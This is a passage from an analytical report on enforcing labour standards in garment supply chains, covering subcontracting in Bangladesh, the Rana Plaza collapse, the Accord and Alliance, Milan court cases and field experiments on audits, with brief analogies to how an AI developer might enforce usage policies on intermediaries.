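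The figure of 1,000 informal workshops, however, was only an assumption and may be too low. The survey teams found 153 informal subcontractors and 185 direct exporters in the two sub-districts. If the same ratio held for all 3,200 direct exporters, Bangladesh would have about 2,600 informal workshops with some 146,000 workers, or nearly 4% of the workforce. The two sub-districts may not be typical of the country. Still, on either estimate, informal workshops employ a small share of workers but add a thousand or more places where a brand's order might end up. Neither estimate includes registered subcontractors, which can be much larger. Tazreen, where 112 people died, clearly had more than the 55 or so workers per workshop used in these estimates.

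Later mapping did not settle the argument. A pilot study by BRAC University in Dhaka found more than 8,000 garment facilities, over a third of them subcontractors. The center welcomed this as confirmation in *Assessing the true size of the garment industry in Bangladesh* (2017). The university's full map, based on a street-by-street census, showed 3,485 factories in December 2021. The counts differ largely because they used different definitions. According to Chowdhury and Shajahan, who worked on the map, it includes only factories that export at least 80% of what they make. Its first instalment listed just 13 subcontracting facilities, as the center complained in *Mapping the Garment Industry in Bangladesh* (2019). The map therefore supports the lower estimates for mainly exporting factories, but does not show how many workshops take their overflow orders.

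The project did locate 800 exporting factories that belonged to neither trade association, and anyone could look them up for free. Brands showed limited interest, according to *Comprehensive mapping of ready-made garment factories in Bangladesh* (2022), an evaluation by the Laudes Foundation, which helped fund the project.

The Bangladeshi counts also seem inconsistent with the order records, in which suppliers in Bangladesh subcontracted only 0.15% of orders without authorisation, compared with 48% in China and 54.5% in Vietnam. The records begin six months after Rana Plaza, when buyers were watching Bangladesh closely, and they cover only about two dozen factories there. The street survey recorded whether workshops produced for export, but not whether the buyer had agreed to it. Both findings can be true, but neither gives a national rate of unauthorised subcontracting.

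### The supplier in the middle

Most brands leave the second tier to their direct suppliers, an arrangement that formal models treat as delegation. In *A More Sustainable Supply Chain* (2020), Verónica Villena and Dennis Gioia studied three multinationals with a good reputation for sustainability, nine of their first-tier suppliers and 22 suppliers further down, in Mexico, China, Taiwan and the United States. The multinationals expected their standards to cascade from one tier to the next, but this seldom happened. The researchers found violations in every country and in all three industries.

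Many of the lower-tier firms knew little about the standards and had nobody on staff to deal with them. Those that did know had little to gain by complying, since the multinational was not their customer. The multinationals also caused some of the trouble by placing orders that exceeded a supplier's capacity or setting deadlines it could meet only with heavy overtime. A supplier in that position is unlikely to press its own suppliers about working hours.

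Miriam Wilhelm and colleagues call the first-tier supplier's position "double agency" in *Sustainability in multi-tier supply chains* (2016) because the supplier has to follow the code in its own factory and also enforce it on subcontractors. Following the code well does not make a supplier good at enforcing it. An auditor who visits the supplier sees how well it complies in its own factory. Enforcement costs the supplier money and may force it to give up its cheapest subcontractors, and the buyer often doesn't notice whether the supplier enforces the code.

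Wilhelm and colleagues conclude from three case studies that suppliers are more likely to pass a code on when the buyer rewards that work separately and can see some of what happens in the second tier. Whether suppliers do so also depends on their staff and money, how the buyer uses its power, and whether the buyer's purchasing and sustainability departments want the same thing. Three cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, but the last one fits the order records, in which lower prices went with more unauthorised subcontracting.

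A router has the same double role, since it must follow OpenAI's policy and also apply it to its customers. If Wilhelm and colleagues are right, a router that follows the policy might not enforce it on its customers unless OpenAI rewards it for doing so.

### Luxury brands in the Milan courts

The same thing has happened in Italy, sometimes a short drive from the brand's own offices, so distance and weak governments don't explain all of it. The Court of Milan has placed several fashion companies under judicial administration for failing to prevent the exploitation of workers in their supply chains. A court-appointed administrator supervises each company while it keeps trading. The court started with Alviero Martini in January 2024, followed by units of Armani and Dior that spring, a Valentino unit in May 2025 and Loro Piana that July.

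In these cases, the brand hired a contractor that had little or no production capacity of its own and passed the work to Chinese-owned workshops in Italy. In the Dior case, according to Reuters' account of the court documents, electricity records pointed to work through the night and on holidays, and someone had removed safety devices from machines to make them run faster. Dior paid one supplier €53, excluding materials, to assemble a handbag that it sold for €2,600.

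Loro Piana's order passed through two firms before it reached the workshops. The company said that its supplier had concealed the subcontractors in breach of contract, and that it ended the relationship within 24 hours of finding out. Walmart offered much the same defence after Tazreen. Loro Piana's defence did not persuade the Milan court, which faulted the company for not checking its suppliers properly. By contrast, the American court in *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* had held that a contractual right to inspect suppliers created no duty to inspect them.

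Judicial administration is a preventive measure, and the first five companies were not themselves under criminal investigation. The Armani and Dior units were released from administration early, in February 2025, after changing how they checked their suppliers. In November 2025, prosecutors went further and put the shoemaker Tod's and three of its managers under criminal investigation. Tod's denied wrongdoing. The following month, investigators asked 13 more brands, including Gucci and Prada, for documents on their suppliers and internal controls.

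## What changed in Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza collapse

A brand can know where its clothes are made and still fail to protect the workers who sew them. Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer, bought clothes from a supplier called Pearl Global, which passed work to New Wave, a manufacturer with factories in the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka. Doorey (2025) recounts in *Lost in Translation* that Loblaw had approved this arrangement, that its representatives had visited the building, and that its orders made up about half of New Wave's work. Loblaw's supplier code also applied to subcontractors, so it covered this second-tier manufacturer in writing, and the size of its orders gave Loblaw considerable influence there.

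### The building and its audits

Rana Plaza was built in 2006 on a former pond, without proper permits. It had four floors of shops and two of offices. Two more floors were added later, and a ninth was nearly finished by April 2013. The building was too weak to support the generators and machinery of garment factories.

On 23 April 2013, cracks appeared in the columns of Rana Plaza and officials ordered everyone out. Later that day the owner, Sohel Rana, announced that engineers had approved the building, and factory managers told their workers to come back. The next morning the power failed and diesel generators started on the upper floors. The building collapsed at about 9 a.m., killing more than 1,130 people and injuring about 2,500.

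Several companies had audited factories in the Rana Plaza building before it collapsed, with mixed results, though LeBaron and Lister (2015), in *Benchmarking global supply chains*, write simply that the factory had passed a compliance audit only months earlier. Two of the factories, New Wave Style and Phantom Apparels, had been audited against the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a scheme run by European retailers. Clean Clothes Campaign's *BSCI 10th Anniversary Shame over Rana Plaza* points out that BSCI audits did not cover building safety, even though another garment factory in the same area had collapsed in 2005 and killed more than 60 workers.

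An Indian affiliate of the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland audited Phantom in June 2012 to check working conditions, not the building's structure. ECCHR, a human rights organisation, later filed a complaint about the audit. Its *More for show than safety* says that the audit report described the building's construction quality as good. TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018) replies that construction defects were not the subject of the audit and that social auditors have no expertise in structural analysis. The German government office that handled the complaint found nothing to suggest that the audit had contributed to the collapse. That is a reasonable finding about blame, but auditors who could not judge the structure should not have rated it, because a buyer reading the report could easily have thought that somebody qualified had inspected it.

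Loblaw's auditor, Bureau Veritas, offered a basic social audit for $1,200, which the factory paid, and a structural check of the building for another $2,000. Loblaw chose only the basic audit. The auditors still reported 21 violations at New Wave in 2011 and nine more in 2012. Bureau Veritas put New Wave's failure to produce its factory licence in its second-highest risk category. The 2011 report also included photographs of illegal floors jutting out over the original building. According to Doorey, neither Loblaw nor Bureau Veritas followed up on any of the violations.

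The narrow scope of the audits therefore explains only part of the failure. Loblaw had evidence that should have prompted questions about the building, but nothing obliged it to act. When survivors and victims' relatives sued, an Ontario court held in 2017 that Loblaw had no responsibility to protect New Wave's employees and no control over their employer. It dismissed the case and ordered the plaintiffs to pay Loblaw and Bureau Veritas about C$2.3 million in costs. The Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in 2018 (Agarwal, Beaulne and Schiff, *The Rana Plaza Class Action*, 2019).

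### The Accord and the Alliance

Unions and campaigners had been asking brands for a safety agreement since 2010. Two companies, PVH and Tchibo, signed one in 2012, but it could not take effect until more large buyers signed, and they had not done so even after the Tazreen fire. After Rana Plaza, the unions issued a revised version on 5 May 2013. It came into force that month with 43 brands from 13 countries, according to IndustriALL, one of the two international union federations that signed it.

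After the Rana Plaza collapse, brands and unions signed a binding contract called the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, which the International Labour Organization chaired. Engineers inspected the brands' supplier factories, and the Accord published their reports and a repair plan for each factory. The brands had to agree to commercial terms that let the factories afford the repairs. If an owner refused to make the repairs, every signatory brand had to stop ordering from that factory. A union that thought a brand was breaking the contract could take the brand to arbitration.

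Several North American companies rejected these terms and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. Its 29 members included Walmart, Gap and Target, according to the International Growth Centre's *Improving labour standards*. The Alliance also inspected factories, demanded repairs and dropped suppliers that didn't cooperate. But the companies ran it themselves, no union was a party to it, and its members made weaker commitments, including on paying for repairs.

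The first round of Accord inspections covered 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards, about 72 per factory, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord reports on factories inspections*. Typical problems were blocked exits, missing fire doors and weak structures.

The two union federations, IndustriALL and UNI Global Union, used the arbitration clause twice in the first five years, against two brands whose names remain confidential. They alleged that the brands had not made their suppliers finish repairs on time and had not agreed terms that let the suppliers pay for them. The brands argued that the claims were inadmissible, but lost that argument in 2017. Both then settled, one for $2.3 million, most of which went towards repairs at more than 150 factories, so no tribunal decided whether either brand had broken the agreement. Still, the unions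 had their own contract with the brands, unlike the workers in *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* and the Loblaw case, whose claims the courts had dismissed without a trial.

The two programmes' results look similar. The Alliance reported 93% of repairs complete when it closed, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*. The Accord had reached 91% by January 2020, Just Style also reported. The figures for suppliers each programme cut off come from Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*, which appears to have swapped the two totals, so the table switches them back.

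| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Brands and unions | Companies only |
| Who could enforce it against a brand | Unions, through arbitration | Other members |
| Share of repairs completed | 91% (January 2020) | 93% (final report) |
| Suppliers cut off by 2018 | 96 of roughly 2,000 | 168 of roughly 800 |

These figures suggest only tentatively that the unions' power to enforce the contract made little difference to the repairs. Many factories supplied members of both programmes, so a repair that the Accord required could also count towards the Alliance's total. The programmes also did not fully trust each other's inspections. In August 2014 the Alliance's chair objected when the Accord rejected its reports on some shared factories (Tauscher (2014), in *Statement by Alliance Chair Ellen Tauscher*). The Alliance cut off about a fifth of its suppliers, compared with a twentieth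 for the Accord, and dropping the worst factories may have raised the Alliance's average, as in the audit archives.

### What workers told the government's surveyors

The programmes report their own repair rates. Bangladesh's Labour Force Survey is a more independent source because surveyors interview people at home, with no auditor or buyer involved. A factory that coaches its workers for an audit has little reason to coach them for a government survey of jobs and pay.

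Economists have used the survey for a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period, assuming that both would otherwise have followed the same trend. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, used six rounds of the survey, from 2003 to 2016. They compared garment workers with other workers before and after the collapse, and added a third comparison between the districts with most of the export factories and the rest of the country. Nagashima (2024), in *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?*, identifies the export districts as Dhaka, Gazipur, Narayanganj and Chittagong.

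To illustrate the third comparison with invented numbers, suppose pay rose by 25% for garment workers in the export districts and by 12% for other workers there, a gap of 13 percentage points. If garment workers elsewhere also gained 3 points more than other workers, foreign buyers probably didn't cause that part of the gap. The method subtracts those 3 points and attributes the remaining 10 to the response to Rana Plaza.

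Bossavie and colleagues found that working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations and wages rose by about 10%. Their index combines answers about sick leave, maternity leave, written contracts, injuries, dangers and abuse. If the index follows a bell curve, this improvement would move a worker from the 50th percentile to about the 79th. It is far larger than any change in the audit records of Nike, HP or Fair Wear, although those use different measures.

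The wage result is less certain. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, a working paper by Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020), compared garment workers with a weighted mix of other industries whose trends were similar before the collapse. In that comparison, working conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Women's wages rose by about 20% in 2013, but by 2016 they were 20 to 25% lower than they would have been otherwise. Women also seemed less likely to have a written contract, but the trends before the collapse did not match well enough to rely on that result.

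The same economists thus reached opposite conclusions about wages from the same survey, depending on whom they compared garment workers with. The published version deserves more weight because it replaced the working paper and uses the difference between exporting districts and others. *Policy solutions to improve working conditions in export manufacturing* (Heath 2024) repeats the published version's conclusion that wages rose and conditions improved. But only the improvement in conditions appears under both methods.

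Several things could bias even that result. The survey began asking about injuries, dangers and abuse only in 2013, so its only answers to those questions from before the collapse come from the first three months of that year. Nobody can check whether conditions were already improving. Some unsafe factories closed, which may also have raised the average. The comparison group was also affected if garment workers moved into other industries or if employers in those industries became more careful.

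Bossavie and colleagues describe their result as the net effect of all the responses to the Rana Plaza collapse, not just the Accord and the Alliance. In December 2013, in response to workers' protests after the collapse, the government raised the minimum wage for low-skilled garment workers by 77%, from 3,000 to 5,300 taka a month. The law required employers to pay it whether or not any brand had a code.

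### How the named retailers reacted

Campaigners and journalists quickly identified 29 international retailers that had bought clothes from factories in Rana Plaza. In *The effects of the Rana Plaza collapse on the sourcing choices*, Koenig and Poncet used monthly French customs records to test whether the publicity changed where those retailers bought their clothes.

In *The effect of the Rana Plaza collapse on multinational firms imports*, Koenig and Poncet (2021) compared retailers named in connection with the collapse with other importers, before and after it, and imports from Bangladesh with imports from elsewhere. The named retailers' imports from Bangladesh fell by 37% relative to those of other importers. Their total imports did not fall, and they bought more from countries closer to France, including Portugal, Morocco and Turkey. France's total imports from Bangladesh kept growing.

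*Reputation and (un)fair trade* (Koenig and Poncet, 2019), an earlier version of the study, adds that the named retailers bought smaller quantities but that their import prices did not change. Brands that had joined the Accord or the Alliance but had not bought from Rana Plaza showed no similar fall, so a general loss of confidence in Bangladesh is an unlikely explanation.

The 37% may overstate how much business Bangladesh lost. If other importers took over the factory capacity that the named retailers gave up, their own imports rose, which widened the gap between the two groups. But the direction of the effect is clear. Koenig and Poncet think the retailers were trying to limit the damage to their reputations. A consumer boycott would probably have reduced the retailers' total imports too.

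The publicity had mixed effects for workers, because it can push a brand either to improve its suppliers or to leave them. A factory owner who had just paid for new fire doors might lose an order to Morocco because someone else's building had collapsed. A similar scandal in AI could lead a developer to stop using intermediaries altogether, including those that enforced its policy well.

### Fires and deaths

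Fires in garment factories fell from 250 in 2012 to 30 in 2015, with no deaths in 2015, according to fire department figures that the Alliance's James Moriarty cited in The Express Tribune. The Clean Clothes Campaign estimated that about 40 workers had died in safety-related incidents at garment factories in the five years after Rana Plaza, Devex reported.

The years before Tazreen and Rana Plaza are a fairer comparison than the disasters themselves, which would make almost any five years look safe. Doorey describes three earlier disasters between 2005 and 2010 that killed 116 workers, or about 19 a year, and there were others. The later rate was about eight deaths a year in a larger industry. But factory deaths are concentrated in a few disasters, so a single fire could have reversed the comparison.

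### What the reforms left out

The Accord dealt mainly with building safety. Its inspectors looked for fire, electrical and structural hazards, and it did not set wages or guarantee workers a union. The survey index still rose, although it has no question about the strength of a building and covers matters outside the inspectors' remit, such as abuse and sick leave. Either the pressure on factories extended beyond the inspections or something else was improving conditions at the same time, and the survey data don't show which.

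In theory, employers in a competitive labour market pay extra for dangerous work, so making a job safer should reduce its pay. Nagashima explains why this may not have happened in Bangladesh. If a few large employers dominate the market, they can hold wages below the competitive level, which leaves room to improve both safety and pay. The rise in the minimum wage would also have pushed wages up. This explanation fits the published result, but the study does not test it directly.

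The complaint about money is harder to answer. According to the working paper by Bossavie and colleagues, factories paid for most of the repairs themselves while buyers pressed them for lower prices. Some factories raised workers' production targets to cover the cost, and others closed. The Accord was supposed to prevent this by making brands agree to terms that factories could afford, but the two arbitration cases suggest that not all of them did. The French import data don't settle the matter because they show only that named retailers' prices moved like everyone else's, which could also happen if all buyers were demanding lower prices.

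The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Bangladesh’s garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences* extends the argument about costs, warning that expensive safety rules can put garment workers out of work. Some workers surely did lose their jobs when factories closed. But the Labour Force Survey shows only a short-term dip in garment employment, which had largely disappeared by 2015.

The programmes' largest gap was subcontractors. They inspected factories that their members listed as suppliers, which left out workshops that received orders without the brand's knowledge. The household survey includes people who work in such places, so the average improvement covers them too. Large factories may also have become more reluctant to give work to small ones, which would fit the order records, in which unauthorised subcontracting was very rare in Bangladesh from late 2013. But this evidence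 does not show that conditions improved inside the workshops. Some workshops may have lost their export orders, and anyone who left the industry as a result no longer appears among the garment workers in the survey.

### The programmes and the law by 2026

The Accord closed its Bangladeshi operation in 2020 and handed its inspections to the Ready-Made Garment (RMG) Sustainability Council, a national body with factory owners, brands and unions on its board. Campaign groups that had signed the original Accord as witnesses doubted that such a body could reliably carry out a binding agreement. The manufacturers' association rejected this, and Clean Clothes Campaign disputed its reply in *BGMEA Issues Statement with False Claims and Unsubstantiated Commitments*. In The Daily Star's *Not much done since Accord left*, a labour activist complained that the Council had inspected too few factories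 during the pandemic. The association said it had "zero tolerance for backsliding" but conceded that certification might be slower than expected.

By the end of June 2026, inspectors had found 156,325 hazards in 1,773 factories and verified that 81% of them had been corrected, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The remaining hazards averaged about 17 per factory, including some that factories said they had fixed but the Council had not yet checked. The 81% rate isn't comparable with the Accord's 91% in 2020 because the Council changed its method of calculation in January 2026.

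Many factories can also have unfinished repairs even when the overall repair rate is high. In January 2020, when the Accord reported a repair rate of 91%, only 273 factories had completed their initial repairs. More than a decade after the collapse, the number had reached 665 of about 1,800, according to The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy*. Industry leaders blamed a shortage of staff, slow follow-up inspections and the programme's expansion to cover boilers and new hazards.

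Follow-up inspections found 60,413 of the 156,325 hazards, or 39%. Some may have been there all along, but others probably appeared as owners moved machines, blocked exits or extended buildings. The Council had verified only 13% of the boiler repairs needed, partly because it began regular follow-up visits for boilers in June 2025. It had been stricter about the 641 boilers with critical defects. Owners had repaired about half of these, and the rest were shut down.

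The binding agreement between brands and unions continued after the handover. It became the International Accord in 2021, and its signatories extended it to Pakistan in 2023. Lawler (2026) reports in *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord* that it had 300 signatories by September 2026, the most so far. The part that covers Bangladesh runs until 31 December 2026. The International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* says hundreds of factories have yet to complete their repairs, and that brands and unions are preparing to negotiate a renewal.

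Legislators also responded to Rana Plaza, most directly in France. Modern Ghana's *How a pioneering French law emerged from the ruins* traces the country's 2017 duty-of-care law to the disaster. The law requires the largest French companies to plan how they will prevent serious harm in their supply chains, and people with a legitimate interest can take them to court if they don't. Germany's supply chain law, which followed in 2023, requires large companies to look for risks at their direct suppliers, but at suppliers further down only when they have specific indications of a problem. A brand could therefore comply with much of the German law without looking for the factories where its subcontracted orders end up.

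Germany and the European Union have since moved to weaken their due diligence laws. In September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to abolish companies' reporting duty and limit fines to serious violations. The EU adopted a due diligence directive in 2024 for companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. Legislators later raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, dropped an EU-wide rule on civil liability and postponed the start to July 2029. Many clothing brands will therefore fall outside the directive, and for them a private contract such as the Accord remains the stronger obligation.

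### What set this episode apart

Loblaw's code before the collapse was typical in that nobody outside the company could see its audit reports or make it act on them. Loblaw had power over its supplier, because it could have cancelled its orders at any time, but acting on the reports would have meant losing a cheap source of clothes.

The Accord changed each of these conditions. Because many buyers had signed, a factory owner who refused to make repairs could not simply switch to another signatory, and stood to lose a large part of the export market. A brand that insisted on repairs was also less likely to be undercut by its competitors. Unions could bring a claim against a brand that did nothing. Anyone could look up a factory's hazards, and still can, in the International Accord's *Bangladesh factories* database.

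The evidence doesn't show how much each of these contributed, because they all arrived within a few months, along with a higher minimum wage and worldwide attention. The Alliance, a partial comparison, had collective buyers and the threat of lost business but gave unions no power over its members. Its factories reported about as many repairs as the Accord's. This suggests that the threat of losing many customers at once prompted much of the repair work, though that is only a guess because the programmes overlapped.

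OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries carries a similar threat of lost business. If one intermediary's ban bound the others, as Huxiu believes, users would face something like the Accord's joint refusal to buy. But a router cut off by OpenAI could still switch to another developer's models, while a factory cut off under the Accord could not sell to any other signatory. If OpenAI ignored a router's violations, no one could take it to arbitration as the unions did with two brands.

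## Experiments on what makes private rules change conduct

The Bangladeshi factories that came under pressure after Rana Plaza were not chosen at random, so economists had to estimate how they would have fared without that pressure. A randomised trial removes much of this guesswork by using a lottery to choose who gets a programme. The groups with and without the programme start out roughly alike, so any later difference between them probably comes from the programme. Few companies allow such trials with their suppliers. Where there was no lottery, researchers have looked for a close substitute, such as a pass mark that separates factories with almost identical scores.

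### Auditors whom the polluter doesn't pay

Heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat must send the regulator a yearly emissions audit, and each plant normally hires and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether auditors would report more honestly under a different arrangement. Plants were paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

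The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A lottery placed about half of them under new rules for two years. Each of these plants got a randomly chosen auditor, paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

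The engineers also checked some plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants kept within the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance, compared with about 5% under the new ones. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at once also reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors.

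Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly in wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of that fall, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, and only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. An AI developer that improves its monitoring but suspends only the worst offenders should expect mostly those offenders to change their conduct.

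The trial tested four changes as a package, so it can't show that ending payment by the plant would have been enough. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without the repeat measurements, for example, a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen. They can partly isolate the effect of the accuracy bonus, because the pollution auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, but the timing wasn't randomized.

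The rule also came from a government rather than a buyer. In the year before the trial, about a tenth of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once. A clothing brand can't do that to a factory, though it can stop ordering from it.

### Buyers enforcing a safety law

*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) examines whether buyers can make suppliers follow a local law that the state barely enforces. After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh required factories with 50 or more workers to set up a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Factory owners resisted, the government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules, and few factories complied. The 29 buyers in the Alliance had promised to enforce the law on their suppliers.

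The Alliance started its programme at 41 supplier factories, chosen by lottery from 84, and left the other 43 until after the study. Two managers and two workers from each factory's committee received two days of training, and the committee drew up a plan to comply with the law. The Alliance then checked on the committee's progress for six months by email, phone and visits. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence risked suspension by every Alliance member. Researchers visited each factory three times during 2017 and 2018, and the table compares the two groups at the second and third visits.

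| Outcome | About 5 months after the first visit | About 10 months after the first visit |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | Up 0.22 standard deviations | Up about 0.22 |
| Safety indicators | Up 0.14 to 0.16 | Up 0.08, could be chance |
| Job satisfaction and well-being | Down 0.14 to 0.15, borderline | Up 0.07 to 0.11, could be chance |
| Wages | No clear change | No clear change |
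| Employment | No clear change | No clear change |
| Output per hour worked | No clear change | No clear change |

By the second visit, 56% of committees in the programme had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% in the waiting group. Workers in the programme's factories were somewhat more likely to be using protective equipment and machines with proper guards. Visits to factory clinics fell by about 15%, though only 62 factories had usable records and the result is borderline. Officially recorded injuries rose slightly. Most of the increase was in minor injuries, and Boudreau attributes it to better reporting.

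The result on productivity matters because owners often say that they can't afford to comply. One factory in the waiting group partly shut down during the trial, which made the others look more productive by comparison. Excluding that factory, Boudreau can rule out a short-term fall in productivity of more than about 3% with reasonable confidence. Costs may be higher elsewhere. Boudreau cites a study of multinationals in Costa Rica, where suppliers subject to private enforcement lost sales and jobs while their workers' earnings rose.

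The effect also varied with how well a factory was run. Boudreau measured this by how often managers said they held production meetings with workers, and split the factories into two halves. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the half with more meetings and by only 0.08 in the other half. Safety followed the same pattern, although that difference could be due to chance. Job satisfaction fell only in the worse-managed factories, perhaps because the committee showed workers that their managers wouldn't listen. Management quality wasn't randomly assigned, so something else about the factories may explain these differences.

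The trial is also a rare check on a buyer's own records. Of 36 factories that had started the programme by the second visit, 13 had committees that had not done a risk assessment, but the Alliance had recorded all 13 as having done one. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the document, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. A buyer relying on those records would have overestimated how well its programme worked.

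All but one of the factories in the trial had already set up a committee, at least on paper, so the results are mainly about making committees work rather than creating them. The factories still waiting for the programme knew their turn would probably come, and they improved too, which may have made the programme's effect look smaller. The Alliance helped pay for the research but had no right to block publication.

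Unlike most research on supplier codes, this trial included factories beyond the first tier. About a third of the factories did not export directly but did work such as washing and embroidery, or made hangers and labels. Boudreau planned comparisons by factory management, size, location and earlier compliance, but not by tier, so the average effect may not apply to these lower-tier factories. The Alliance also knew about all of them, so the trial provides no evidence about workshops that receive orders in secret.

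### A failing grade with and without a penalty

Many researchers and companies have come to favour cooperation with suppliers over punishment. They argue that factories often break rules through ignorance or poor organisation, and that threats make managers less willing to ask for help. Amengual and Distelhorst (2020) tested this in *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards*, using Gap's records on 1,366 supplier factories in 33 countries.

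From 2010 until mid-2016, a factory that failed Gap's yearly audit got extra help and closer follow-up, but rarely lost business as a result. After that, the managers who placed orders also warned failing factories that they might lose Gap's business. Gap carried out the threat, dropping more than 40% of the factories that failed twice in a row in 2017 and 2018, according to Rotman Insights Hub's *Good intentions don't fix compliance violations — but consequences can*.

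The study relies on the audit's pass mark. A formula turns each factory's violations into a score, and factories below the pass mark fail. If the pass mark were 60, factories scoring 59 and 61 would be almost the same, except that one had failed. Comparing their next audits estimates the effect of the failing grade, a method called regression discontinuity. It works only if nobody adjusts scores to help factories pass. At Gap, a computer calculates the score after the auditor has left, and the formula is confidential.

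Before penalties, failing an audit made almost no difference to a factory's next result. With penalties, failing improved compliance at the next audit by 0.8 standard deviations and raised the chance of passing by 22 percentage points. Rotman Insights Hub reports this as "22 per cent more likely", which is a smaller effect. If half of these factories would have passed anyway, an increase of 22 percentage points brings the pass rate to 72%, while an increase of 22% brings it to 61%. The published version, *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (2025), also uses percentage points.

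Suppliers with a longer relationship with Gap responded more strongly, but again only when there were penalties. They probably had more to lose.

The comparison around the pass mark is convincing within each period. Attributing the difference between the periods to penalties requires a further inference, because Gap made the change under new managers in the years after Rana Plaza. But a general rise in concern about labour conditions would have affected factories that passed as well as those that failed, so any other explanation would have to involve something that changed only for those that failed. One possibility is that Gap began re-auditing some of them after six months instead of a year. To avoid this problem, Amengual and Distelhorst used only each factory's first audit after the change to classify it as passing or failing.

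A factory that fears losing its orders also has more reason to deceive the auditor. Amengual and Distelhorst found similar results in audits by Better Work, an independent programme run by two international organisations, so favouritism by Gap's own staff is unlikely to explain them. But, as with HP's suppliers, a factory could deceive both sets of auditors. According to Rotman Insights Hub, the most improved suppliers concentrated on their worst violations, such as unpaid benefits and blocked exits. Some of these fixes could be temporary, since a manager can clear an exit just for the day of an audit.

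Gap kept giving failing factories technical support after 2016, so the findings don't show that threats work without help. Factories that passed also got a plan for correcting violations, so the near-zero result concerns only the failing grade and the additional support, and doesn't show that help is useless. The estimates apply to factories near the pass mark, and a factory far below it might try harder or give up.

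*Cooperation and Punishment in Private Regulation of Labor Standards*, Re:Structure Lab's brief on the study, presents it as evidence about first-tier suppliers. Gap's auditors recorded unauthorised subcontracting in only about 2% of audits, although it was common in the order records from the Asian sourcing company. The two sets of suppliers differ, but auditing the first factory is a poor way to find work that it has sent elsewhere. Some factories may have passed their audits by sending their most difficult orders to a subcontractor, which would improve Gap's scores without improving conditions for the people doing the work.

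### Helping factories work differently

Nike also tried to help suppliers by encouraging them to adopt lean manufacturing, which organises production to reduce waste and delays and usually gives workers more responsibility for quality. In *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?*, Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke (2015) examined whether this also improved working conditions, using a difference-in-differences comparison of factories that had and had not adopted lean methods. Their sample included more than 300 factories in 11 developing countries.

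Adoption was associated with a 15-percentage-point fall in noncompliance with labour standards, mainly those on wages and working hours, but had no detectable effect on health and safety. By contrast, the audit archives show more progress on safety than on wages or hours. A plausible reason is that overtime depends on how a factory schedules its work, which an auditor can criticise but not fix. This explanation also fits the earlier finding that suppliers scored higher when Nike's production and purchasing staff visited more often.

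Factories were not randomly assigned to adopt lean methods, so those that did may have had more capable managers or closer ties with Nike, and may already have been improving faster. The study also concerns factories in Nike's own supply chain and gives no reason to think that they passed the methods on to subcontractors.

### Whether better conduct brings more orders

The threat of losing orders gives a factory a reason to meet the minimum standard but not to exceed it, which would take a reward. The sourcing agency records analyzed in *Does Compliance Pay?* (Distelhorst and Locke, 2017) suggest that factories that meet social standards get more business, although many noncompliant factories kept exporting.

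*Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* (Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin, 2020) combined audit and purchase-order data from a clothing and equipment retailer with a strong reputation for its work on labour conditions. The retailer persuaded factories to improve and dropped those with poor compliance, but it did not increase orders as factories' compliance improved. The two studies concern different buyers, so both findings may be right. Neither study assigned compliance at random, so a factory that improved its compliance may also have become faster or more reliable, and a buyer could be rewarding that instead.

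If a retailer that takes labour standards seriously doesn't reward suppliers for improving, other retailers may not either. Its suppliers then have much the same incentives as the plants in Gujarat, which reduced their pollution only where they risked severe punishment.

Dependence on a few buyers may also deter misconduct. *Do Major Corporate Customers Deter Supplier Misconduct?* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that firms with concentrated customer bases were less likely to commit misconduct. Such firms have more to lose if one customer leaves, but large customers may also choose better-behaved suppliers.

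### Which conditions the studies support

These studies support four conditions under which outside rules changed conduct, though not equally well.

| Condition | Main evidence | Strength | Beyond the first tier? |
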